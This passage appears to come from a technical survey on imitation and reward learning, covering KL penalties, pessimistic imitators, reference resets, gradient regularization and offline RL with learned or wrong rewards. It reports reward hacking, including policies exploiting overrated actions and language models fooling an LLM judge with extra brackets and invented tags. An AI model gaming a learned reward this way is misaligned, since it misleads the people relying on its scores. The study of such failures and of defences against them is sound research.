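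A KL budget of 10 lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the agent was farther from human writers than from the model of them. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The experiment does show that a one-time increase in KL divergence can produce a lasting change in behavior. They acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple. The reward was also chosen by hand rather than inferred from demonstrations.

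### Using the lowest estimate

Their proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. Here is how that works with three clones in the truck example:

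| | Stay in lane | Overtake | Shoulder | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone A | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | – |
| Clone B | 0.650 | 0.349 | 0.001 | – |
| Clone C | 0.750 | 0.248 | 0.002 | – |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Lowest | 0.650 | 0.248 | 0 | 0.102 |

The reference policy that led to driving on the shoulder is the average. If the reference is instead the lowest estimates, any use of the shoulder has an infinite penalty.

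If one of the models is the true demonstrator, the lowest estimate never exceeds the demonstrator's own probability for any action. Every log-ratio in the KL divergence is then at least as large as it would be against the demonstrator, so

KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ demonstrator)

A policy within a given budget of this imitator is therefore within the same budget of the actual person, which the ordinary clone couldn't guarantee.

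Deciding which models to keep is difficult. The imitator ranks them by their probability given the data, and keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. To be 95% sure of never dropping the true model, α must be below 0.05 times that model's initial probability. If the shortest program for the true model is 100 bits long, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so the imitator may keep a vast number of models and often ask for help. In theory the requests become rare over time, but only because the imitator learns from the answers, which a fixed log can't supply. Cohen and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to approximate the method efficiently. They suggest a small ensemble of models as a possible step, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

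*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that a computer can run. The method draws an output from one of k models, chosen at random, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the models' s lowest estimates for that output divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, the probabilities in the truck example exactly match the bottom row of the table. A second round would cut abstentions from 10% to 1%. With s = 1, allowing R rounds raises each action's probability to at most R times the lowest estimate, so a policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator could exceed its divergence from this reference by at most log R, or 2.3 for ten rounds.

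That calculation requires only that, for each action, at least one clone doesn't overestimate how often the drivers take it, which can be a different clone for each action. But clones trained in the same way on the same log may share their errors, and the failure of ensembles in the door experiment suggests that they do.

Reducing abstentions can also undo the protection. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant of consensus sampling that flips a coin after R rejections and sometimes returns one of the rejected outputs instead of abstaining. If every output drawn was the shoulder, the variant could return it even though one clone gave it zero probability. A policy regularized to that sampler could then produce the shoulder often and incur only a finite penalty.

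## What does the constraint cost in performance?

The performance lost to a constraint is the difference in true reward between the policy it produces and the best policy that the same data and learned reward could have supported. Even if the reference policy copied the demonstrator perfectly, the constraint would hold the optimized policy back wherever the demonstrator could have done better.

This gap is easiest to interpret when the reward is correct, because there is then no reward error to exploit. In the truck example, the best policy always overtakes in the next lane and earns 1. The table shows how far the KL-penalized policies fall short of that, both with a correct reward of −2 for the shoulder and with the learned reward of 3:

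| β | Shortfall with the correct reward | Shortfall with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.66 |

The middle column shows the performance lost to the constraint, and any further loss in the last column comes from exploitation. At β = 1, the constraint accounts for almost the whole shortfall. A designer with a correct reward should keep weakening the penalty, but with the learned reward that soon becomes disastrous.

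### Why imitation sets a ceiling

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves its ceiling theorem by comparing the slopes of Q and the cloning term at the best action. Q is flat there, but the cloning term still slopes toward the recorded action, so for any finite weight on Q, the policy can raise its total score by moving away from the best action.

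Suppose drivers joining a highway merge d km/h too slowly, and that merging x km/h too slowly has a value of −k·x². TD3+BC then maximizes

−λ·k·x² − (x − d)²

and the maximum is at x = d/(1 + λk). If the drivers are 10 km/h too slow, the policy is 5 km/h too slow at λk = 1, 2 km/h at λk = 4 and 1 km/h at λk = 9. The lost value falls with the square of the error, to 25%, 4% and 1% of what the drivers lose. The theorem therefore shows that the cost is never zero, but not that it is large.

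Under a KL penalty, the loss in performance also depends on how much the drivers' speeds vary. If the speeds follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best policy is too slow by d/(1 + 2kσ²/β) on average. If β is set so that this error is 5 km/h when σ is 5 km/h, the same β gives an error of 8 km/h when σ is 2.5 km/h. Drivers who all make the same mistake are therefore harder to improve on than drivers whose speeds vary.

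The slope argument has exceptions. If the best action is at the limit of what the car can do, such as full braking, Q may still be rising there, and a finite weight can be enough for the policy to reach it. The squared-distance penalty also pulls the policy only toward the average recorded action, so it doesn't reduce performance if half the drivers are too fast and half are too slow by the same amount. The paper's KL version of the theorem doesn't have these exceptions, because the policy still gives some probability to any inferior action that the reference takes.

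In the paper's two-dimensional test, the best action was (0, 0), and an action's value was minus its squared distance from that point. The recorded actions were centered on (2, 2), with a variance of 1 in each direction. With an accurate critic and TD3+BC's default setting, λ would be 0.25 and the formula would put the policy at (1.6, 1.6). That would earn −5.1, compared with an average of −10 for the recorded actions. Of the three cloning terms tested, weighted likelihood came closest to the best action, perhaps because it gives better recorded actions more weight.

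### Replacing the recorded action

The paper's remedy changes which actions the policy imitates. Halfway through training, the method starts comparing each recorded action with one proposed by a slowly updated copy of the policy. If moving toward the proposed action follows the slope of Q more closely, the policy clones that action instead. The method weakens the cloning term for proposals whose Q-value is far from the average for that state, since those estimates are the most suspect.

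Adding this method to TD3+BC raised its score from 98.0 to 111.6 on a dataset of mediocre and expert runs by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its average score over nine locomotion datasets rose from 75.3 to 87.7. The average gain across four algorithms was 7.5 points on the datasets with the most poor actions and 4.4 on those with the fewest, which is consistent with the theorem. But TD3+BC's average on four maze datasets rose only from 0.2 to 2.0, so imitation of poor actions probably wasn't the main obstacle there. The comparison may also exaggerate the gains, because the researchers chose one of the method's settings separately for each kind of locomotion dataset but ran TD3+BC at its standard settings.

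All these tests used a correct reward, so they measure how much imitation reduces performance, not how well it protects against a wrong reward. When the method did not weaken suspect proposals, its locomotion average fell to 74.3, slightly below plain TD3+BC. Errors in Q were enough to make replacement harmful even with a correct reward. This is a concern for learned rewards, because a reward that overrates an action would also raise its Q-value, and the method uses Q to choose which actions the policy should copy.

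Weakening the cloning term also protects less than it might seem to. When a suspect proposal has replaced a recorded action, the weakened term pulls the policy only slightly toward either one, so that example hardly constrains the policy.

### When good behavior is rare

The constraint reduces performance more when most of the data come from poor drivers. Suppose some drivers merge at the right speed and the rest are 10 km/h too slow. At λk = 4, the trained policy is 1 km/h too slow if half the drivers merge at the right speed, and 1.9 km/h too slow if only one in twenty does. The second policy loses 3.6 times as much value.

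A KL penalty has the same problem. Suppose the only options are staying behind the truck and overtaking, and overtaking is better by 0.5. For the policy to overtake 90% of the time, the penalty's weight β must be about 0.16 if drivers overtake 30% of the time, and about 0.07 if they overtake 1% of the time. With β at 0.07, an equally rare mistake would become just as common if the learned reward rated it 0.5 better than staying behind.

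Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, call such datasets *imbalanced* and give the example of a driving log with many average drivers and few very good ones. They measure imbalance by subtracting the average return from each drive's return, setting negative differences to zero, and averaging the squares. This doesn't measure how much performance is lost by staying close to the data. If good drives return 100 and the rest return 0, the imbalance is 1,250 when half the drives are good and about 98 when one in a hundred is, although imitation falls much further short of the good drives in the second case.

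Density-ratio weighting gives some recorded actions more influence than others. The weights are set to maximize the weighted average reward, with one penalty for violating the condition on flow between states that DICE methods use and another for relying on too few examples. Both the value term and the constraint use these weights, so the policy has to stay close mainly to the better behavior.

Reweighting the data generally worked better than treating it all equally in tests on 72 datasets. Each dataset mixed random behavior with runs from a better policy, and the better runs made up 1% to 50% of the mixture. A simpler method that weights each run by its total return was competitive when runs began in similar states. It did worse when starting states varied, because a poor policy that happens to start near the goal can also earn a high return.

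All of these methods need a reward for every recorded step. If that reward is learned, its errors help decide which demonstrations the policy must stay close to. For a single decision, weighting each recorded action by exp(r/η) and then applying a KL penalty of strength β is equivalent to one penalty of strength β′ on the original data, where

1/β′ = 1/β + 1/η

In the truck example, η = 0.5 and β = 1 give β′ = ⅓. The policy uses the shoulder 47% of the time and its true reward is −0.50, compared with 0.679 without reweighting. Hong and colleagues choose their weights differently, but their weights also favor whatever the learned reward scores highly.

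They also found that weighting both terms worked better than weighting only the constraint. They suspect that the policy can exploit unrecorded actions in states where the constraint is weak. Any method that relaxes the constraint around poor demonstrations could have this problem, since the learned reward may be no more accurate there.

### Moving the reference during training

Another way to reduce the price is to replace the reference policy with the current policy every so often, then continue training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study these *reference resets* in language models trained online. If each round reaches its optimum, the first gives

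π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

and the second, starting from π₁, gives

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β)

After k rounds, the policy is the same as with a fixed reference and a strength of β/k. In the truck example, four rounds at β = 1 lead to the disastrous policy at β = 0.25. The penalty seen during training gives little warning of this:

| Round | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original clone | True reward |
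|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.679 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 2.70 | −0.501 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 5.79 | −1.664 |

Resets did better than a smaller β in experiments, although in theory they offer no advantage over it. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons against human-written summaries, compared with 62.2% when trained with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets clearly won in three of four setups, and the fourth was nearly a tie. No fixed β matched resets in the 1-billion-parameter experiment, and neither did lowering β to β/k in round k while keeping the original reference.

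Since the ideal optimum is the same, the difference must come from how training approaches it. During each round, the slope of the learned return with respect to the network's parameters first rose and then fell, and as it fell, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a long round moves the policy away from narrow peaks in the learned reward. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar actions, a sufficiently narrow peak must be an error.

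On a second task, general instruction following, resets slightly outperformed an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest model but did worse for two larger ones, where their win rates were 27.1% against the penalty's 27.6% and 49.2% against 52.8%. Resets also require many more training steps and remove any fixed limit on the policy's distance from the demonstrator.

### Price and protection in the same task

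Ackermann and colleagues also tried dropping the KL penalty and discouraging narrow peaks directly. Their *gradient regularization* maximizes

learned return − γ · (length of the gradient of the learned return)²

where γ sets the strength. They estimate the effect of the second term by computing the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small step along the first gradient.

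They compared this with a KL penalty on grade-school math problems, using two kinds of reward. In one, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the answer from 1 to 5. Both versions also gave points for formatting. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved:

| Reward | Policy size | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
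|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 7.9 percentage points and the larger one's by almost nothing. With the judge, training without the penalty left the larger model far below the 37.5% it had solved before training. Unconstrained policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and the penalty prevented most of that damage. The researchers didn't tune the penalty for these problems, so a better strength might have reduced performance less. In the ODIN experiments, stronger penalties similarly limited answer length but lowered win scores.

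Gradient regularization did best in every row, which suggests that much of the performance lost to the KL penalty was avoidable. But Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favor rewards that are flat but wrong. If a learned reward overrates driving on the hard shoulder equally along its whole length, it has no narrow peak there, so the method would do little to keep the policy off the shoulder. The theory also assumes that the true reward changes gradually, but in traffic a few centimeters can separate a safe pass from a collision.

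### Making the reward pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution into the reward instead. They start with an ordinary reward model trained on recorded preferences, then adjust it to minimize

(score of the best-of-n policy) − (score of the reference policy) + weight · (error in predicting the preferences)

The reward model assigns both scores. Best-of-n sampling selects the answers that the reward model currently scores highest, and the adjustment lowers their scores relative to those of the reference policy's answers. The last term limits this pessimism, because lowering the score of an answer that people preferred increases the prediction error.

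They then trained a summarization model with 1 billion parameters on each reward, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones:

| Reward | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Removing the KL penalty badly hurt performance with the ordinary reward but improved it with the pessimistic one, even though the policy ended up at a KL divergence of 114 from the reference. A policy can therefore move far from the reference without exploiting the learned reward, and a KL penalty can exclude good policies. However, the best result with the pessimistic reward was only 0.6 points above the best with the ordinary reward. The advantage was larger in a second task, writing positive movie reviews, where the score was the true reward. The pessimistic reward led to a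 score of 98.3 there, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, the best-of-n policy for the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it doesn't apply to the policy trained without a penalty. At n = 64, which they used for the adjustment, the best-of-n policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples from, far less than the trained policy's divergence from the reference.

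The adjustment can also correct only errors that appear in the samples. In the truck example, a batch of 64 samples from the reference would include the shoulder about 6% of the time, so repeated sampling would soon reveal the error. If the reference used the shoulder once in a million decisions, only about one batch in 16,000 would include it. The reward could stay wrong there, and a policy trained without a penalty might still find the error. A KL limit at least restricts how often the policy can use such an action, even if nobody has noticed the error.

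This method is harder to use with demonstrations alone because there are no recorded preferences to limit the pessimism. The first two terms are almost the same as the objective in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which raises the demonstrator's score relative to the policy's. Without preferences or some other restriction on the reward, the adjustment could penalize everything the demonstrator didn't do, and a policy trained on the result would have little reason to depart from the demonstrations.

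## When does the result merely reproduce the demonstrator?

A strong penalty can make a trained policy merely copy the demonstrator, but the same can happen for other reasons. The inferred reward may only encode the demonstrator's habits, so maximizing it reproduces them. Or the training algorithm may produce nearly the same policy whatever the reward is. In either case, a good score may seem to show that reward learning worked when the reward added nothing.

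### Inference and optimization can cancel out

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that training on a reward inferred by maximum-entropy methods can merely reproduce the demonstrator. Suppose the inferred reward can be any function, and training maximizes that reward plus the same bonus for randomness used in the inference. The trained policy then has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure, so it earns the demonstrator's return under every reward, including the true one.

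The proof starts from a problem with no reward in it. Among all the occupancy measures possible in the environment, find the most random one that gives every state-action pair the same share of time as the demonstrator does. Only the demonstrator's own occupancy measure qualifies. A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to attach a price to each constraint, which here gives

min over r of { max over ρ of [ H(ρ) + Σ r(s, a)·( ρ(s, a) − ρ_demo(s, a) ) ] }

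where r(s, a) is the price for the pair (s, a). This is the same contest between a reward and a policy that defines maximum-entropy inference, with α = 1. The inferred reward is therefore a list of prices under which the demonstrator's behavior is the best choice. H is strictly concave, so at those prices the inner problem has only one solution, the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Training on the inferred reward means solving that inner problem.

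For a single decision, training undoes the inference. The inference sets each action's reward r to α times the logarithm of its frequency in the demonstrations, plus a constant. Training with a randomness bonus of weight α then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α), so the policy chooses each action as often as the demonstrator did.

The timid drivers in the truck example stayed in their lane 70% of the time, but the policy trained on the reward inferred from them stayed 85% of the time. Inferring the reward and then training on it didn't reproduce the drivers' behavior because training penalized distance from the cloned policy instead of rewarding randomness. The drivers' habits counted twice, once in the reward and once in the cloned policy, which squared the odds of staying in the lane.

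Exact matching is a poor goal with a finite log. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment the recorded share of most state-action pairs is zero, so a policy that matched exactly could never visit them, just because the log lacks data on them. The inferred reward for those pairs would also have to be minus infinity. Practical methods therefore restrict the reward or penalize extreme values. Ho and Ermon prove that the policy then minimizes a distance from the demonstrator's occupancy measure, minus the bonus for randomness, and that the form of the restriction or penalty determines which distance. For their own algorithm, the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

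Restricting the reward doesn't by itself make the policy better than the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator picks one of two actions 80% of the time, and each action's reward must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. To reproduce that 80/20 split at α = 1, the two rewards must differ by log 4, or about 1.39, but they can differ by at most 1. The policy therefore splits 73/27, which is closer to chance than the demonstrator is.

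### The ratio of two strengths

The cancellation depends on the strength β used in training being equal to the strength α assumed in the inference. Suppose the learned reward is

r(a) = α · log[ π_demo(a) / π_ref(a) ]

and training maximizes it under a KL penalty of strength β toward the same reference. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so

π\*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · [ π_demo(a) / π_ref(a) ]^(α/β)

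With two actions and a reference that gives them equal probability, the optimized policy's odds are the demonstrator's odds raised to the power α/β. The table shows this for a demonstrator who chooses one action 80% of the time and the other 20%. The last column keeps the same reward but uses the clone as the penalty's reference, which changes the exponent to 1 + α/β.

| Strength in training | Even reference | Clone as reference |
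|---|---|---|
| very large β | 50/50 | 80/20 |
| β = 2α | 67/33 | 89/11 |
| β = α | 80/20 | 94/6 |
| β = α/2 | 94/6 | 98/2 |
| β = α/4 | 99.6/0.4 | 99.9/0.1 |

With an even reference, the policy reproduces the demonstrator only at β = α, and a stronger penalty moves it toward chance. With the clone as reference, it reproduces the demonstrator only as β becomes very large, and any finite β exaggerates the demonstrator's preference. The exaggeration improves the policy only if the demonstrator's usual choice was the right one.

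### A reward made from the clone

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, turn this formula into a method. They clone the demonstrator, use α·log(clone / uniform) as a fixed reward, and then improve the policy with additional trials, recordings or a model of the environment. They call the reward *coherent* because the clone is already optimal for it. Many other methods learn the reward and the policy together, and their early, inaccurate rewards can quickly undo the gains from cloning.

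The clone remains optimal over many steps, for a simple reason. With a uniform reference and β = α, the value of a state is

V(s) = α · log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/α )

Suppose V is zero in every state that could come next. Then Q equals the reward, and each term of the sum becomes the clone's probability for that action. These probabilities sum to 1, so V(s) is also zero. Every state therefore has the same value, and accounting for future states doesn't change the policy.

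This argument doesn't depend on how one state leads to another. If a designer trains a policy in a simulator of icy roads, using a coherent reward learned from dry-road driving, the best policy at β = α still brakes as the drivers did on dry roads. For the same reason, training gives the policy no incentive to return to familiar states after drifting away from them. It reproduces the clone, including the clone's mistakes in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

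Watson and colleagues show that the coherent reward is one member of a larger family. For any function V of the state, the reward

α · log[ π_demo(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] + V(s) − γ · (average of V(s′))

also has the demonstrator as its optimal policy, provided that the average uses the environment the demonstrator acted in. In a new environment, the members of this family can favor different behavior. That a policy trained on an inferred reward matches the demonstrator in the original environment is therefore no evidence that the reward will carry over to another one.

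In practice, the method doesn't have to return the clone unchanged. Its second stage has its own strength β and can use the clone as its reference instead of the uniform policy. With the clone as reference, familiar states become more valuable. If β = α, a step in a state where the clone splits 80/20 between two actions is worth 0.31α more than a step in an unfamiliar state where the clone is undecided. Optimization then favors returning to the demonstrations, provided that the network architecture Watson and colleagues use keeps the clone undecided away from them.

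*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* applied an improved version to robot arms. The researchers froze pi-0.5, a large cloned policy, trained a small second policy with the coherent reward, and executed the average of their actions. Performance held steady or improved on all six simulated tasks, with a success rate of at least 90% on five. On a real robot, training needed less than 30 minutes of practice.

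These gains don't contradict the theory, because the policies learned from much more than the fixed demonstrations. Each simulated run used about 500,000 new steps, and the environment signaled when the task was complete.

### Repeating the process

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, repeats a similar step many times. In each round, a new model learns to tell the human-written answers in a fixed dataset from answers written by the previous model. If training reaches its optimum, the new model's probabilities are

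π_new ∝ π_old · ( π_demo / π_old )^(1/λ)

where λ is the strength of regularization. This is the power formula with α = 1 and the old model as the reference.

With λ = 2 and an 80/20 demonstrator, a model that starts at 50/50 moves to 67/33, then 74/26, then 77/23. Once it reaches 80/20, the ratio inside the brackets is 1 for every answer and the process stops. SPIN in effect recalculates the reward relative to the latest model, so the incentive to change disappears once the model matches the data. In the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues studied, the learned reward stays the same from round to round, so each reset takes the policy farther.

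Training may not reach a fixed point even if one exists. Each exact update multiplies the gap between the current log-odds and their fixed point by 1 − 1/λ, so if λ is below ½, the updates overshoot by more every time. At λ = ⅓, odds that start at 1 go to 64 and then to 1/64, although the fixed point is 4.

### CLARE aims at a mixture

Offline methods that add other recordings to the demonstrations can reproduce a blend of the two. Yue and colleagues prove that CLARE's contest between reward and policy has the same solution as a matching problem. Inside the learned model of the environment, the policy's occupancy measure should be as close as possible to

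target = ( ρ_demo + v·ρ_all ) / Z

apart from a bonus for randomness. Here ρ_demo is the share of each state-action pair in the demonstrations, ρ_all is its share in all the recordings together, v(s, a) is a weight that the method sets for each pair, and Z makes the total 1. If every weight is zero, the target is the recorded demonstrator.

The weights that Yue and colleagues recommend minimize their bound on the gap to the demonstrator. These weights remove a state-action pair from the target if the environment model's error there exceeds its lowest error by a large enough margin, which is about 0.01 when γ = 0.99. They divide the removed pair's share equally among the recorded pairs where the model is most accurate.

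For example, suppose the demonstrators spend 60% of their time on open roads, 30% at junctions and 10% in snow. The model is unreliable in snow and most reliable on open roads and in a parking lot that appears only in the other recordings. If we treat each setting as one pair, the target becomes 65% open roads, 30% junctions, 5% parking lot and no snow. The policy avoids snow and visits the parking lot because of how reliable the model is in each, whether or not anyone wants the car there. The calculation does not favor driving better than the demonstrators.

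Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots with 10,000 recorded steps. The table gives the true returns.

| Robot | Expert | Medium policy | Cloning, expert data | CLARE, expert data | CLARE, half expert and half medium | CLARE, half expert and half random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 3,496 | 1,666 | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 1,423 | 1,436 | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 |
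| Ant | 5,173 | 3,969 | 1,798 | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,668 | 242 | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 |

With expert data alone, CLARE did far better than cloning and reached between 46% and nearly 100% of the expert's return, depending on the robot. When recordings of the medium policy replaced half of the expert data, CLARE's return was within 5% of the medium policy's on three of the four robots. This is consistent with a target that blends the two sources, but the mixed datasets had half as many expert steps, which could explain much of the drop.

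In a separate test, with equal parts expert and medium data, Yue and colleagues varied the dataset size from 2,000 to 100,000 steps. They report that CLARE reached expert performance on each robot once it had enough data. The theory predicts this kind of result, because more data can bring the policy closer to the expert, but matching occupancy measures does not push it to outperform the expert.

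### When the reward does nothing

Offline training can also produce a good policy from a reward that contains no information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or their negatives. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. The table shows scores for ATAC, an algorithm with pessimistic value estimates, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

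| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, varied quality | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, every wrong reward led to a higher score than the true one, and all of them beat cloning by a wide margin. This happened because a Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings are also the best ones, and there are no data after a fall. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to anything that leads out of the data, so the policy learns to stay upright, and the recordings of upright robots mostly show them hopping forward. The recorded runs lasted 457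 steps on average, cloned policies lasted 541, and policies trained on the zero reward lasted almost the full 1,000.

Cloning doesn't capture this because it imitates one step at a time. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid containing a key and lava, where recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava. The clone copies moves toward the lava because the data include them. The pessimistic method avoids these moves because the recordings that follow them are short, and it reaches the key with any of the three wrong rewards.

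Li and colleagues describe this as a constrained problem in which the policy maximizes whatever reward it is given while staying within the data in the long run. A wrong reward does no harm if every policy that does well on this problem also has a nearly optimal true return. Data from an optimal demonstrator meet this condition for any reward that depends only on states and actions, because following the demonstrator is the only way to stay within the data.

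The half-cheetah robot can't fall over, so all its recordings have the same length. When the data mixes medium and expert runs, a policy can stay within it and perform well or badly, and only the reward can separate the two. Wrong rewards then led to policies that performed well below the clone. The true reward also made a large difference on the varied Hopper data, which came from many different policies.

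The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the medium Walker2d data, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with the zero reward. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return, scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on the medium Hopper data with each of the four rewards, so even the correct reward did not improve its performance.

Robot-arm tasks gave mixed results. Their recordings ended when the task succeeded, which again gave the algorithm information about the task. ATAC succeeded at inserting a peg 82% of the time with the true reward and 88% with the zero reward, compared with 58% for cloning. Cloning did better at picking objects from a bin, succeeding 72% of the time, compared with 41% for ATAC with the true reward and 49% with the zero reward.

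Two features of the experiments made the wrong rewards look more harmless than they would be in practice. Li and colleagues used the true score to tune each algorithm separately for each dataset and reward. When they used a wrong reward, they also removed the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data. Otherwise, falling would have counted as staying within the data. Removing these steps required knowing that falling was bad, which was information the wrong reward didn't include.

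### Checking whether the reward did any work

Li and colleagues suggest training with wrong rewards as a routine control, and propose a score for how much a dataset helps by itself:

best achievable return / ( best achievable return − lowest return from a wrong reward )

If the best achievable return is 100, the score is about 12 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the half-cheetah mixture. The score is infinite if even the lowest return from a wrong reward reaches the assumed best. When the score is high, good performance on the dataset is weak evidence that the reward mattered.

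A designer can apply the same control to a learned reward by comparing the policy trained on it with a clone and with a policy trained by the same algorithm on a meaningless reward. The learned reward has contributed something useful only if its policy beats both of the others. In the table above, ATAC with the true reward beat cloning by 31 points on the medium Hopper data, but the comparison with the zero reward shows that the reward wasn't the cause. On the half-cheetah mixture, the true reward added 45 points over the zero reward.

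In Sestini and colleagues' TD3+BC experiments, the learned reward passed this test on the locomotion datasets, judging by total scores. On the robot-hand datasets, it led to higher scores than the meaningless rewards but far lower scores than cloning.

A shuffled reward is a fairer meaningless-reward control for TD3+BC than a zero reward, because TD3+BC's scaling rule magnifies noise when the Q-values are small. To make one, the designer randomly reassigns the learned reward's values among the recorded steps, which preserves their average and spread but breaks their connection to behavior. A single shuffle can give a rare action a high reward by chance, so the designer should repeat the control with several different shuffles.

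If a method's only safeguard is an exact KL penalty, a zero reward leads back to the reference policy (the clone) at every β, so any difference between the trained policy and the clone must come from errors in training. With either control, the designer should keep β, the data and the treatment of final steps the same, or the comparison will also measure the effect of changing them.

All these scores require trials with a known true reward. Without such trials, a designer can still compare the actions the policies choose in held-out recorded states. If the policy trained on the learned reward and the policies trained on shuffled rewards nearly always agree there, the learned reward has had little influence in familiar situations. The policies could still behave differently elsewhere.

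Disagreement shows that the reward influences the policy, but not that the influence is good. In the truck example, the policy puts the car on the hard shoulder once in a thousand decisions with a zero reward, and 88% of the time with the learned reward at β = 0.25. By this test, the learned reward has a large influence.

### When copying is the right result

Reproducing the demonstrator is the right outcome if the demonstrator already does what the designers want and the clone's drift is the main problem. The gain over cloning can be large. With expert data on the half-cheetah robot, CLARE earned twenty times as much reward as a clone of the same expert.

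In this case, the theory also gives the designer a principled choice of strength, which is to use the same regularizer, at the same strength, as the inference assumed. This requires no knowledge of the true reward. Ho and Ermon's own algorithm trains the policy directly to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, without finishing reward inference first, but it needs trials in the environment.

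Copying the demonstrated behavior is the wrong outcome if the designers inferred a reward in order to correct the demonstrator. If drivers are too timid to overtake, a policy that matches them exactly is too timid as well. Li and colleagues warn that when the requirement to stay within the data determines what an offline policy does, the policy can also pick up social biases from the data, and that relabeling the data with a different reward can't easily correct them. The designers would then have to change which behavior the data contains.

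## How far can a constrained policy improve on a flawed demonstrator?

Holding a policy near the demonstrator limits how much good an accurate reward can do, as well as how much harm a wrong one can do. Suppose each episode, such as one complete drive, earns a true reward between 0 and 1. A policy can then beat its reference policy by at most

gain ≤ √( KL/2 )

where KL is the divergence between whole episodes, which adds up the divergences of all the steps. The gain can't exceed the total variation distance between the two policies' episodes, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to √(KL/2). A budget of 0.02 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) therefore allows a gain of at most 0.1. A better reward or training algorithm can't raise this limit, because neither appears in it.

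The budget covers a whole episode, so small divergences at each step can add up to a total large enough to make the limit loose. The steering bias in an earlier section had a KL divergence of 0.02 at every step. Over the 90 steps of a nine-second scene, that comes to 1.8 nats, which allows a gain of up to 0.95.

If an episode can only succeed or fail, the exact limit also depends on how often the reference policy succeeds. The table gives the highest success rate each budget allows.

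| Reference policy's success rate | 0.02 nats | 0.5 nats | 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 22% | 58% |

The square-root formula is nearly exact for the first row at small budgets, but it gives far too high a limit when success is rare. All these limits apply to improvement over the reference policy. If that policy is a clone that performs worse than the demonstrator, some of the gain only brings it up to the demonstrator's level.

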